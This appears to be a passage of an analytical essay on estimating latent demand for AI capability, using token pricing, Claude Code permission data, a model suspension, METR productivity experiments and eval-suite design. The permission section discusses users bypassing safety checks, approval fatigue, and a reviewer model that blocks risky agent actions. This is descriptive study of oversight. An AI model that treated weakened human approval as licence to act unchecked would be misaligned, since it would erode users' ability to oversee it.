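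Demirer and colleagues also found that the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant in 2025, although the price of any given level of performance was falling. Customers were evidently spending the savings on better models. In Ramp's data for 2026, by contrast, the average price that US businesses paid fell 41 percent between March and September. Customers may have started to find cheaper models sufficient or been cutting budgets.

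Cheaper models also improve quickly. By Tunguz's figures, the best model in August 2026 scored about two-thirds higher than the best of the previous November, and the six models that carried most of OpenRouter's traffic scored 77 percent as high as the best. Those six were therefore almost 30 percent better, on that index, than the best model of nine months earlier, and they cost a fortieth of what Fable 5 did. So people can consistently prefer models below the frontier and still use steadily more capability. This doesn't prove that they needed the improvement, since anyone would switch to a model that was both better and cheaper.

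Price comparisons do not establish how much capability deployed AI needs either. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that a model priced 10 percent lower had only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. But cheaper models are usually weaker, so this figure combines the effects of price and quality. Demirer and colleagues compared daily prices for the same model at different providers and found that a 10 percent cut raised use by slightly more than 10 percent, partly because customers switched providers. OpenRouter's data also exclude customers who buy directly from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, as Tunguz acknowledges, and these customers may be the heaviest users of frontier models.

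### Work that never reaches a log

Some gaps come from how researchers collect the records. Baumann and colleagues' data usually omit a session if the programmer abandoned everything the agent produced. The sessions they captured scored an average of 73 out of 100 for success. If a fifth of all sessions were missing for this reason and would have scored zero, the true average would be about 59. To protect privacy, Anthropic drops groups of similar actions that involve too few customers. New uses of AI start with few customers, so this rule hides new kinds of demand when they first appear.

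Better data collection could narrow these gaps, and Anthropic's user survey gathers information that the logs don't contain, though only from regular users. But no company's logs include work that nobody submitted, and reweighting can't recover it, as with the long tasks in the earlier example. If a law firm has never asked a model to run a six-month document review, researchers would have to look for that review in the firm's timesheets and its payments to contract lawyers.

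## What changes in defaults and access reveal

Ordinary records show what people choose while the rules and models stay the same. When a rule or model changes overnight, the people and their work are much the same the next day, so a sudden shift in behaviour can reveal wants that the old arrangement held back. Lifting a restriction can bring out work that nobody did before, but removing a model shows only what people lose from uses they had already found. Anthropic's customers experienced both kinds of change in the summer of 2026.

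### Prompts that users switched off

Claude Code used to ask for approval before every file write and shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that users therefore couldn't start a large task and walk away.

Users could avoid the prompts by clicking "don't ask again", writing a standing rule that allowed certain commands, or bypassing the permission checks altogether. Anthropic reported that by mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed, and 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Among active users of the command-line version, 49.5 percent had written a standing rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

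Many of these rules were broader than they looked. A rule that lets Claude run any Python program lets it do almost anything, because Claude can write the program first. By Anthropic's count, 5 percent had rules that allow every shell command, and another 43 percent had rules like the Python one. These may be shares of all active command-line users, in which case nearly everyone who wrote a rule had in effect removed the limit, or shares of only the people who wrote rules, in which case about half had.

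Prompts were the default, so everyone who stopped them had to act. That makes these figures better evidence of preference than a setting people left unchanged. The figures are not equally strong, because a single click on one day puts someone in the 62 percent, whereas starting a session without checks is a decision about the whole session. But counting sessions gives heavy users more weight. If 10 users start 30 sessions each without checks and 90 users start 10 each with them, a quarter of sessions but only a tenth of users bypass the checks.

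### Autonomy, fatigue or indifference

Users approved 97 percent of the permission prompts they saw. They may want the agent to work autonomously so that they can give it longer tasks. They may be tired of clicking, in which case fewer and better-chosen prompts would satisfy them. Or they may not care whether the agent deserves trust, and would keep approving everything even after a warning.

The approval rate alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. If 97 in 100 proposed actions are harmless, a user who reads every prompt carefully will also approve about 97 percent of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93 percent, so the rejection rate had fallen by more than half. Either better models or less attentive users could have caused that drop.

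Claude can present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users rejected 39 percent of these plans. People evidently do object when a decision seems worth their time, which is hard to reconcile with indifference to what the agent does. This also helps explain why Microsoft's developers mostly said they wanted to approve AI's work before it took effect. Someone can insist on approving the plan and the finished code without wanting to approve each command in between. However, users probably see far fewer plans than permission prompts and have less chance to tire of them, so the difference in how they respond to the two is also consistent with fatigue.

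In one of Anthropic's safety tests, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command, and 13.6 percent of them refused it, while an automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue seems to explain that decline, but it can't be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, because they let through 83 percent even when they were fresh. They may not have understood the commands, or they may not have cared, since they were working in a test environment where nothing of their own was at risk. People guarding their own projects might do better.

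Fatigue with permission prompts doesn't explain work that runs when nobody is there to answer them. The self-driving vehicle company Nuro has research agents that work overnight and return finished pull requests by morning. That work would have stopped at the first permission prompt. Anthropic picked Nuro as a showcase, so the example doesn't show how common such work is, but this kind of demand would tend to be missing from records made under the old default.

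Indifference to safety should be easiest to find among people who bypass every check. Anthropic calls bypassing unsafe in most situations, but it is more reasonable in an isolated environment where the agent can't reach anything important, and some people who bypass checks presumably work in one. Auto mode, the alternative that Anthropic introduced in 2026, offers a better test. It lets routine actions go ahead, while a second model reviews riskier ones and blocks any that look harmful or that the user hasn't authorised. People who want autonomy but also care about safety therefore have a reason to switch from bypassing to auto mode that indifferent people mostly lack. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely, so the company was not indifferent, though its engineers may have been.

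Even careful users may never have considered whether the model can be trusted. Anthropic designed the automatic check mainly around agents that are overeager or make honest mistakes, and said it did not see agents pursuing goals of their own in practice. A programmer who has approved a thousand harmless commands has good evidence that mistakes are rare, but much weaker evidence that the model won't misbehave on some unusual occasion. Many people therefore already grant a model autonomy without settling whether to trust it, but they might act differently if a developer told them plainly that the question was open.

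It matters to safety evaluators which of the three explanations is right, because the remedies differ. Better-designed prompts would restore some oversight among tired users, and a credible warning might restore some among users who want autonomy but care about trust. Neither would have much effect on indifferent users. The explanation hardly matters for forecasting next month's use, because people remove the prompts in all three cases.

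### What the new default can show

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. Many people will use it only because they never change the setting.

Suppose 30 of 100 users dislike prompts enough to switch them off, 10 value them enough to switch them back on, and 60 keep whatever they are given. Under the old default, 30 people work without prompts, and under the new one 90 do. The increase comes entirely from the 60 who keep the default, so it doesn't show that they wanted autonomy. If everyone had to choose, between 30 and 90 percent would prefer to work without prompts. Figures from before August therefore probably understate how many people want to work without prompts, and later figures will probably overstate it. For these figures, the bounds are only approximate, because auto mode adds a safety check that bypassing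 lacks, and because some people take a default as a recommendation.

Anthropic said that users who had already set a different default might see a one-time prompt asking whether to switch. Their answers would be better evidence than the number of sessions in auto mode, because these users would have to decide.

Anthropic also reports that among its Team and Enterprise customers, people who use auto mode ship about 25 percent more pull requests. But these people chose auto mode, and if they were already shipping ten pull requests a week while their colleagues shipped eight, the gap would be 25 percent even if auto mode had no effect. Even if auto mode does increase the number of pull requests, the value of the work may rise by less, since the technical workers in METR's survey reported much smaller gains in value than in speed.

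*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) makes a more careful comparison among Microsoft's engineers. It covers those who were using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in one week of January 2026, and uses the output of engineers who never used either tool to predict what the users would have merged without them. This removes lasting differences between the two groups, but not differences that appear at the moment of adoption, as when someone takes up an agent because a big coding project is about to start.

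The change of default allows a cleaner comparison, because Team customers got auto mode automatically in August while Enterprise customers still had to opt in for a while. If Team users' output rose relative to Enterprise users' just after 14 August, self-selection would be a poor explanation. Researchers could also check whether Team users started handing over longer tasks, which would be better evidence of latent demand than a count of pull requests.

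### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

Fable cost twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, the strongest Claude model that remained available. But according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, Anthropic had planned to include it in subscriptions at no extra cost until 22 June, so many of its first users were not paying the higher price. Customers who paid by the token also adopted it quickly. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that within four days, on a service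 that passes companies' requests to many models, Fable was receiving 22 requests for every 100 that went to Opus 4.8.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the suspension as a natural experiment. Claude Code can add a line to a pull request naming the model that helped write it, so Hua could identify 297 developers who had used Fable in its first three days. Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but not Fable. While Fable was available, 82 percent of the Fable users' Claude-assisted pull requests listed it. During the suspension, about 75 percent listed Opus 4.8.

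Losing Fable barely affected how much work these developers finished. Hua estimates that access to it raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.4 to 4.3. Counting pull requests made with and without AI, each developer opened an average of 4.8 a day before Fable's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. Hua also examined five ordinary upgrades to newer Claude models, where developers chose to switch. The merge rate fell by 0.9 points, but the change was not reliably different from zero.

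Anthropic's customers did not leave in large numbers after Fable was withdrawn. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post based on OpenRouter data, puts Anthropic's share of tokens at 20.7 percent in the week of Fable's release and 17.6 percent in the last week of June. Meanwhile the Chinese company Z.ai, which had just released a cheap open-weight model, GLM-5.2, went from nothing to 6.7 percent. The post attributes Anthropic's loss mainly to GLM. But MiniMax, another Chinese developer, lost 4.3 percentage points without having any model withdrawn, so GLM might have taken much the same share from Anthropic if Fable had stayed. Anthropic also handled more tokens in the last week of June than in the week before Fable came out.

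### Why the loss looked small

Hua suspects that developers were giving agents tasks the older model could already do. This supports Raffel's view that current models are enough for much ordinary work, but we would also expect it if people fit their requests to the models they know. After the upgrades, the developers' pull request descriptions were about as long as before, mentioned about as many files and announced new features about as often. The developers seem to have given the new models the same kind of work as the old ones. In METR's terms, Hua measured something close to uplift on old tasks, which is only a lower bound.

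In three days, Fable's users had little chance to find out what it could do, think of work that had not been worth attempting before and rearrange their weeks around it. The research firm Forrester, which *Quantitative Analysis* cites, judged that companies had not yet integrated Fable deeply enough to lose much when it was suspended. The suspension therefore can't show how much people would miss a model after a year of building their work around it. Hua's comparison of ordinary upgrades can't show this either, because it covers only the week before and the week after each release.

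The merge rate also had little room to rise. During the suspension, the developers were already merging about 92 percent of their pull requests within a week. Getting half of the rest merged would add only 4 points, which is within Hua's margin of error. The upgrades give a tighter limit, since the developers merged 95 percent beforehand. Hua adjusts for changes among developers who did not switch, and the resulting interval excludes gains above about 0.9 points, or roughly a fifth of the pull requests that were not merged. The number of pull requests merged per week, which has no such ceiling, rose 2.4 percent relative to developers who did not switch, but the true change could be anything from a 5 percent fall to a 10 percent rise.

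Merging is a limited measure in any case. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the suspension study, 95 percent of the merges were by the developer who opened the pull request. A merge therefore shows that the developer was satisfied with the code, but not how good it was or how long it took.

Hua's findings still count against the view that users have a lot of difficult work ready for the next model, because some of that work should have shown up within days. If these developers do have a lot of latent demand, most of it is probably work that people need time to discover or reorganise, which neither a three-day release nor a one-week comparison would detect.

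### Who came back, and at what price

When Fable returned, it appeared on 27 percent of the same developers' Claude-assisted pull requests, down from 82 percent. This drop may overstate how many of them had found Opus good enough, because about a third of the pull requests after the return listed no model, and most of those came from one developer with a customised footer. Among the pull requests that did list a model, Fable's share was about 41 percent.

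The terms of access had changed too, so people who wanted Fable as much as before might have used it less. For the first week, subscribers could spend at most half of their weekly allowance on it, and after that they were due to pay extra. Anthropic had also tightened a safeguard, which it said now flagged more harmless coding requests and sent them to Opus 4.8.

On Vercel's service, daily use of Fable returned almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had not used it before. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) concludes that the work returned but came from different customers. The share of new teams could be this high even if every early customer came back, because the early customers had only four days to try Fable in June and newcomers had all of July. For example, if 100 teams used Fable in June and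 all of them returned in July along with 900 new teams, nine in ten of the July teams would be new.

Fable took 13.2 percent of all spending on Vercel's service in July, second only to Opus 4.8. Take-up was weaker among the businesses in Ramp's data, and Ramp concludes that Fable had revealed an upper bound on what businesses will spend on AI. This is a limit on price. In late July, Anthropic launched Opus 5, which Fortune describes as close to Fable but cheaper. It soon overtook Fable in business spending, according to *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*, a Financial Times article reposted on the Link mailing list. This suggests that many businesses that had declined to pay for Fable would use most of its capability at a lower price. The article also cites Ramp's chief economist, who thought that government rules on data retention, an obstacle unrelated to capability,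 had held back Fable's adoption.

Anthropic was also rationing Fable. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* reports that from 20 July, subscribers on the more expensive plans could use Fable for only half of their allowance, which Anthropic was also cutting by a third. Those on cheaper plans got a one-time credit of $100 and then had to pay by the token. Anthropic acknowledged that demand for Fable had been hard to manage, so records of its use understate how much people wanted at the prices they faced. Willison wrote that many people had been losing sleep trying to make the most of Fable before subscribers lost access. They were presumably enthusiasts, and a subscription made each extra hour free until they reached their limit. Some of them might have used Fable less if they had been paying $50 per million output tokens.

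## Controlled experiments and the tasks withheld from them

Hua needed a government order to separate the effect of Fable from the effect of the people who chose it. Experimenters can do this directly by randomizing when someone may use AI. METR tried this twice with software developers. The second attempt is the best-documented case of selection bias in research on AI at work, because the developers told METR which tasks they were withholding from the experiment and why.

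### The early-2025 experiment

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers earned $150 an hour and reported how long each task took.

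The researchers estimated the effect of AI with a regression:

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\mathrm{AI}_i + \delta \log \hat{T}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $T_i$ is the time task *i* took, $\mathrm{AI}_i$ is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{T}_i$ is the developer's earlier prediction of how long the task would take without AI. Including the prediction adjusts for difficulty, which matters when there are only 246 tasks. In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34 percent longer, but they also happened to be slightly harder. After the adjustment, β is about 0.17, so tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (95 percent confidence interval: 2 to 39 percent).

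The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Their optimism helps explain how an optional tool could slow them down, because they kept using it where it didn't help.

This result is now historical, because the models are long out of date. Even then, it applied to an unusual group of developers who knew their code extremely well, and AI seemed to slow them most on the kinds of task they knew best. Becker and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier experiment in which programmers built a simple web server 56 percent faster with AI. The developers may also have cared about more than time. After the study, 69 percent kept using Cursor, and some said that working with AI took less effort.

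METR's study already showed small signs of selection. METR asked developers to split up any task that would take more than two hours, and one developer said the tasks came "from the small end" of their usual work. Another said afterwards that they were unlikely to join a similar study because they didn't want to give up AI for half of their work. But developers left about as many tasks unfinished when assigned to use AI (six) as when assigned to work without it (seven), and those who finished all their tasks were still 21 percent slower with AI.

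### Why the follow-up missed AI's best cases

METR started a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. Its 57 developers, 10 of them from the first study, worked on over 800 tasks in 143 projects. Becker, Rush and colleagues explain why they think the results are unreliable in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026).

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
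|---|---|---|
| First study (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second study, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the later results is reliably different from zero. New developers also gained less than returning ones, which is odd because METR had recruited the new ones partly from smaller and younger projects, where the first study suggested AI might help more. The difference could be due to chance or to which tasks the developers submitted.

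Between 30 and 50 percent of developers told METR that they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The share of tasks they withheld is unknown. Other people refused to take part. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

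Randomisation makes the tasks done with AI comparable to those done without it, but only among the tasks that developers submit. If a task would take a developer 20 hours without AI and two hours with it, submitting it means an even chance of 18 extra hours of work, or nine hours on average. A task that AI doesn't speed up takes the same time either way. So the more a developer expects AI to help with a task, the stronger the reason to keep it out of the experiment.

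METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to risk doing a long task without AI. Nine extra hours would have earned a developer $1,350 in the first study and $450 in the second. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the missing tasks and developers, but it changed the pay and the tools at the same time, so the results can't show how much each mattered. Pay is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the developer who didn't want to return after the first study had been earning $150 an hour.

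Some developers also had trouble timing their work because they did something else while an agent was running. Suppose a task takes 40 minutes by hand. With an agent, it takes ten minutes of the developer's attention and 50 minutes of waiting, during which the developer works on another project. AI saves 75 percent of the time if only the developer's attention is counted, but if the developer reports the full hour, the task seems to take 50 percent longer with AI.

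Some developers were also less likely to complete a task if they had to do it without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If people mostly give up on the tasks that take longest by hand, the tasks they finish will make working without AI look faster than it is.

Other errors could make AI look better than it is. Some developers said the quality of their work differed with and without AI. If they wrote fewer tests or less documentation with it, some of the time saved came from doing less. People who rely on AI may also get slower at working without it, which would inflate the measured speedup. METR (2026) nevertheless judged that its estimates were likely a lower bound on how much AI speeds up these developers. That seems right because developers expected the largest time savings on the missing tasks, but it depends on a judgement about which errors are bigger.

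### How much the missing tasks could matter

Nobody measured the withheld tasks, so any correction depends on assumptions. Suppose they made up a share *w* of the time developers spent working before AI, and AI cuts the time they take by a fraction *h*. If AI saves a fraction *s* on the submitted tasks, the saving on all of the work is

$$(1-w)\,s + w\,h$$

As an illustration, assume that withheld tasks were a fifth of working time before AI and that AI cuts their time by two thirds. The new developers' saving then rises from 4 percent to about 17 percent, and the returning developers' from 18 to about 28 percent. The confidence intervals, which had included a slowdown of up to 9 percent, would now start at a saving of about 6 percent. (This treats METR's estimates as savings in total hours, which is only approximately right because the regression gives short and long tasks equal weight.)

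The result depends heavily on both assumptions. For the new developers, it varies as follows:

| Withheld share of working time before AI | AI saves a third | AI saves two thirds | AI saves nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 10% | 13% |
| 20% | 10% | 17% | 21% |
| 40% | 16% | 29% | 38% |

METR thinks selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which makes the bottom row less likely. The last column matches one developer's description of tasks that take two hours with AI and 20 without, but that is one person's estimate, and the developers in the first study were badly wrong about how much AI was helping them. The formula also assumes that developers would have done the withheld tasks without AI, so it exaggerates the gain if some of those tasks were new in METR's sense.

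The experiment provides some evidence that developers can partly predict where AI will help. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the public data and estimated an overall time saving of 6 percent. The estimated saving was 12 percent on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5 percent on the other tasks. But TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a large difference, and didn't calculate how much of the difference could be due to chance.

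If the withheld tasks were like the submitted ones with large predicted savings, the correction would be small. If they made up a fifth of the work and had a saving of 12 percent, the new developers' figure would rise only from 4 to about 6 percent. The correction would be large only if the withheld tasks were unlike almost anything METR observed. That is plausible, since developers withheld them for that reason, but the submitted tasks can't confirm it.

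TFD also estimated how much the savings vary between developers, using a model that allows each developer a different effect. The highest estimate for anyone was 25 percent. TFD then made a rough adjustment for selection, with assumptions deliberately chosen to give a high answer:

- Half the tasks are missing, and AI saves seven percentage points more on them than the average, which is the difference between 12 and 5 percent. Averaging 6 and 13 percent gives 9.5 percent.
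- Half the developers are missing too, and they resemble the developer with the highest saving. Averaging that person's 25 percent with 32 percent, which adds the same seven points for missing tasks, gives 28.5 percent.

The average of these two results is 19 percent, and TFD reports about 20. TFD says the figure is neither a true correction nor a best guess. The estimate probably includes too many missing tasks and developers, since METR thought both were in the minority. But the assumed saving of 13 percent on missing tasks could be far too low if many of them were like the task that took 20 hours by hand. The result is close to the 17 percent in the illustration above, but this doesn't make either figure more credible, because both follow from assumptions about tasks that nobody observed.

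### When the experimenter chooses the tasks

METR responded by looking for other designs, including shorter experiments with closer supervision and perhaps higher pay. One option is to randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks, but METR points out that even more people might refuse to take part if they could lose AI completely. An employer can assign tools to its staff, which may reduce this problem. Even so, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* reports that some field experiments of this kind find no significant change in merged pull requests, while others find a significant increase.

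Another option is to give everyone the same tasks, though the experimenter then decides what counts as work. Participants can't withhold the tasks where AI helps most or save the hardest ones for the strongest model. Hua notes that saving the hardest tasks for the strongest model could make it look less productive than it is.

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), the economist Ali Merali compared models of different strengths by randomly giving 300 professional translators one of 13 models or no AI, and having them complete 1,800 tasks. For each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, translators worked 12.3 percent faster and earned 16.1 percent more per minute. The gains were four times as large for less skilled translators, so the apparent value of a better model depends a lot on who takes part.

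Merali (2025) used the same main title for a larger experiment with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks took an average of 26 minutes and included revising a financial report and evaluating supplier contracts. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable result and another $15 if an experienced professional rated it at least 5 out of 7.

Each year of progress in the models reduced the time a task took by about 8 percent. Having any of the models raised basic earnings per minute by 81 percent over working without AI. For these tasks, having any model mattered much more than having a newer one, as Raffel would expect. The 8 percent may also be too high. Merali counted the group without AI as having a model from November 2022, so the trend may partly reflect the gain from having AI at all.

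However, the design left little room for better models to show an advantage. Participants used a text chatbot with few tools. Newer models cut the time for analysis and writing by 10.7 percent a year. For tasks that required other software, such as making a project schedule in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the figure was 4.8 percent and not reliably different from zero. A more capable model can't help much with a spreadsheet it can't open. Merali accepts that the experiment may underestimate what current models can do, especially on such tasks.

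For the analysis and writing tasks, Merali also had graders mark the quality of answers the models produced without human help. Their scores rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in training compute, and the best models averaged over 6 out of 7. People averaged 3.5 without AI and about 4.35 with it, however strong their model was. The people using AI improved the weaker models' answers but made the strongest models' answers worse.

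Participants would have gained from the stronger models' extra capability if they had edited less. Many of them probably lost money by editing, because the bonus required a grade of 5. Someone who looked only at the work people produced with AI would miss that extra capability and conclude that the weakest model was good enough. An experiment can therefore hide the value of capability by limiting the model's autonomy, or by leaving that choice to people who misjudge how much to grant. Merali's tasks were self-contained, which favoured the models working alone, so the lesson may not carry over to work where people know something the model doesn't, such as what a client said last week.

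METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids asking anyone to work without AI. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight working hours to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. Those with Fable took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The blog post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes another way to avoid asking people to work without AI, which is to estimate once how long a set of tasks would take without it and then time people using each new model.

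This looks very different from Hua's finding that access to Fable 5 barely changed how much work developers finished. The difference may be partly because Hua's developers fell back on Opus 4.8, a newer model than Opus 4.6. Hua's merge rate also had little room to rise, whereas someone can usually make a script a little faster. And METR set a hard problem, while Hua's developers brought whatever work they had.

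Hua's objection that assigned tasks don't show whether people get more done in their actual jobs applies to METR's pilot. One optimisation problem is a very small sample, and most people never have to speed up a fine-tuning script. The pilot shows that the extra capability can be useful, but how much people need depends on how much of their work is similarly demanding, including work they don't yet give to AI.

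### From speed to needed capability

METR's two developer experiments measure how much existing AI helps, not how much a better model would add. The selection can even work in opposite directions. Developers withheld tasks that they thought AI did well, so the remaining tasks made existing AI look less useful than it was. In the hundred-task example, leaving out some of the short tasks the model can do would similarly make observed coverage too low. Someone who relied on METR's results could therefore underrate current models and overestimate the need for better ones. The corrections of 10 to 13 percentage points in the illustration can't serve as an estimate of hidden demand for capability.

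The change in developers' attitudes between the two experiments is more relevant. When METR recruited for the first one, no developer expressed concern about losing AI for half of their tasks. In the second, which started only months after the first ended, many developers wouldn't submit certain tasks unless they could use AI. The first experiment found that AI slowed developers down, so an analyst who used that result to judge how much AI they needed would probably not have predicted how soon some would refuse to do certain tasks without it. Lower pay and growing habit explain some of this change, but we would also expect it if better tools brought out latent demand.

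In these experiments, developers have no reason to withhold tasks that AI can't yet do, because they lose nothing if they have to work without it. But these tasks take about as long with AI as without it, so the experiment records no benefit and doesn't measure the value of a model that could do them. The developers' task lists are still more useful than usage records for studying how much capability is needed, because they include work that people wanted done whether or not AI could help. However, the lists are incomplete for the most ambitious projects, which could enter only in pieces because METR asked for tasks of two hours or less in the first study.

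## How test suites come to match current models

An experiment on people at work includes only the tasks that participants agree to do. A test suite, a fixed set of tasks with rules for grading the results, avoids this problem because the model works alone. But someone still has to choose the tasks, and the usual ways of choosing them keep the tasks close to what current models can do.

### Starting from failures

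Anthropic's January 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the usual way to build a test suite. It recommends that teams start with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. It advises teams whose product is already in use to look through their bug tracker and support queue, and to prioritise the failures that affect users most.

This is a sensible way to fix a product, but a failure reaches the support queue only if a customer thought the task worth trying. In the earlier example of a hundred wanted tasks, users attempted 70 and the model failed at ten, all of medium length. A suite built from those failures contains only those ten tasks, so the current model scores zero and looks much worse than it is. The next model can do medium tasks, so it scores 100 percent, even though it can't do any of the twenty long tasks and covers only about a quarter of the whole list's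 value.

Suites also become easier as they age. Anthropic separates capability tests, which should start with a low pass rate, from regression tests, which check that an agent can still do what it did before. Once an agent reliably passes a capability test, the team can reuse it as a regression test. According to Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, the main purpose of a suite is to give developers confidence that a change, such as a new model, hasn't made the agent worse. Tasks that the agent already passes are ideal for this, but they can't show whether a stronger model would let customers bring harder work. Companies may still use such a suite to decide whether to adopt a stronger model. An Anthropic training session for startups covers both building a first suite from production failures and deciding quickly whether a new model is worth adopting.

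The guide does offer one protection against this bias by advising teams to write tests for planned capabilities before any agent can pass them. Anthropic often builds features that work well enough today but are bets on what models will soon be able to do. When a new model arrives, these tests show which bets were right. But the tests cover only capabilities expected within a few months, and only those the product team has thought of.

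### Tasks that builders throw out

Anthropic recommends tasks that experts could pass themselves and on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. This removes badly worded tasks, but also work on which competent people disagree, such as advising a company whether to enter a new market.

If no model passes a task in a hundred attempts, Anthropic considers the task more likely to be broken than too hard for the models. It advises teams to check such tasks, and to write a reference solution for each task to prove it can be solved. But if a task takes a specialist three weeks, the reference solution may also take three weeks, so a team in a hurry has a strong incentive to drop the task.

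People who suspect that a low score reflects a faulty test are often right. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults, including a grader that marked 96.12 wrong because the reference answer was 96.124991. After the team fixed these and gave the model a less restrictive set-up, it scored 95 percent. Anyone who relied on the first score would have greatly overestimated the need for a better model.

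Suppose someone building a test suite has 100 candidate tasks. The current model passes 60. No model passes another 20, of which ten are broken and ten are just hard. If the builder removes only the broken tasks, the current model scores 60 out of 90, or 67 percent. If the builder removes all 20, it scores 60 out of 80, or 75 percent, and a future model that could do the ten hard tasks would get no credit for them.

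### When a test stops separating models

A test is saturated when it no longer separates models because the best ones pass nearly all of it. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026) describes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* how this happened to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93 percent.

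A company's own test suite can saturate much sooner. If a cheap model passes 48 of 50 tasks, a stronger model can pass at most two more, whatever else it can do. Even a perfect score on 50 tasks is statistically compatible with a failure rate of almost 6 percent on tasks of the same kind, and it provides no evidence about other kinds.

The code-review startup Qodo was initially unimpressed by Opus 4.5, according to Anthropic's guide. Its tests asked for code in a single attempt, and the new model's gains were on longer and more complex tasks. Qodo then built a suite of agent tasks that showed the improvement much more clearly. If it had kept the old suite, it would have had apparently good evidence that the previous model was enough. (When Anthropic's own tests saturated, it turned partly to surveys of its staff.)

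### METR's time-horizon suite

METR's time horizon was supposed to avoid this problem by including tasks that take anywhere from a few seconds to many hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the version in use until November 2026. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has clear criteria that a computer can check.

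For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to do the work as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve that can be written as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *P*(*t*) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, and β is how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. To find *h* reliably, METR needs plenty of tasks long enough for the model to fail.

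Lee reports that the hardest tasks in METR's suite take people about 30 hours. Cotra (2026), a METR staff member, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite has many fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones, and that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. The table combines her Opus 4.6 figures with figures from *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* and The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

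| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6, then 14.5 hours, to about 8 or 20 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours with this suite are unreliable, so "at least 16 hours" reflects the limits of the suite as much as the ability of Mythos Preview. The ranking of models is less uncertain than the wide intervals around their estimates suggest. A commenter who appears to work at METR points out under *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which is the same for every model.

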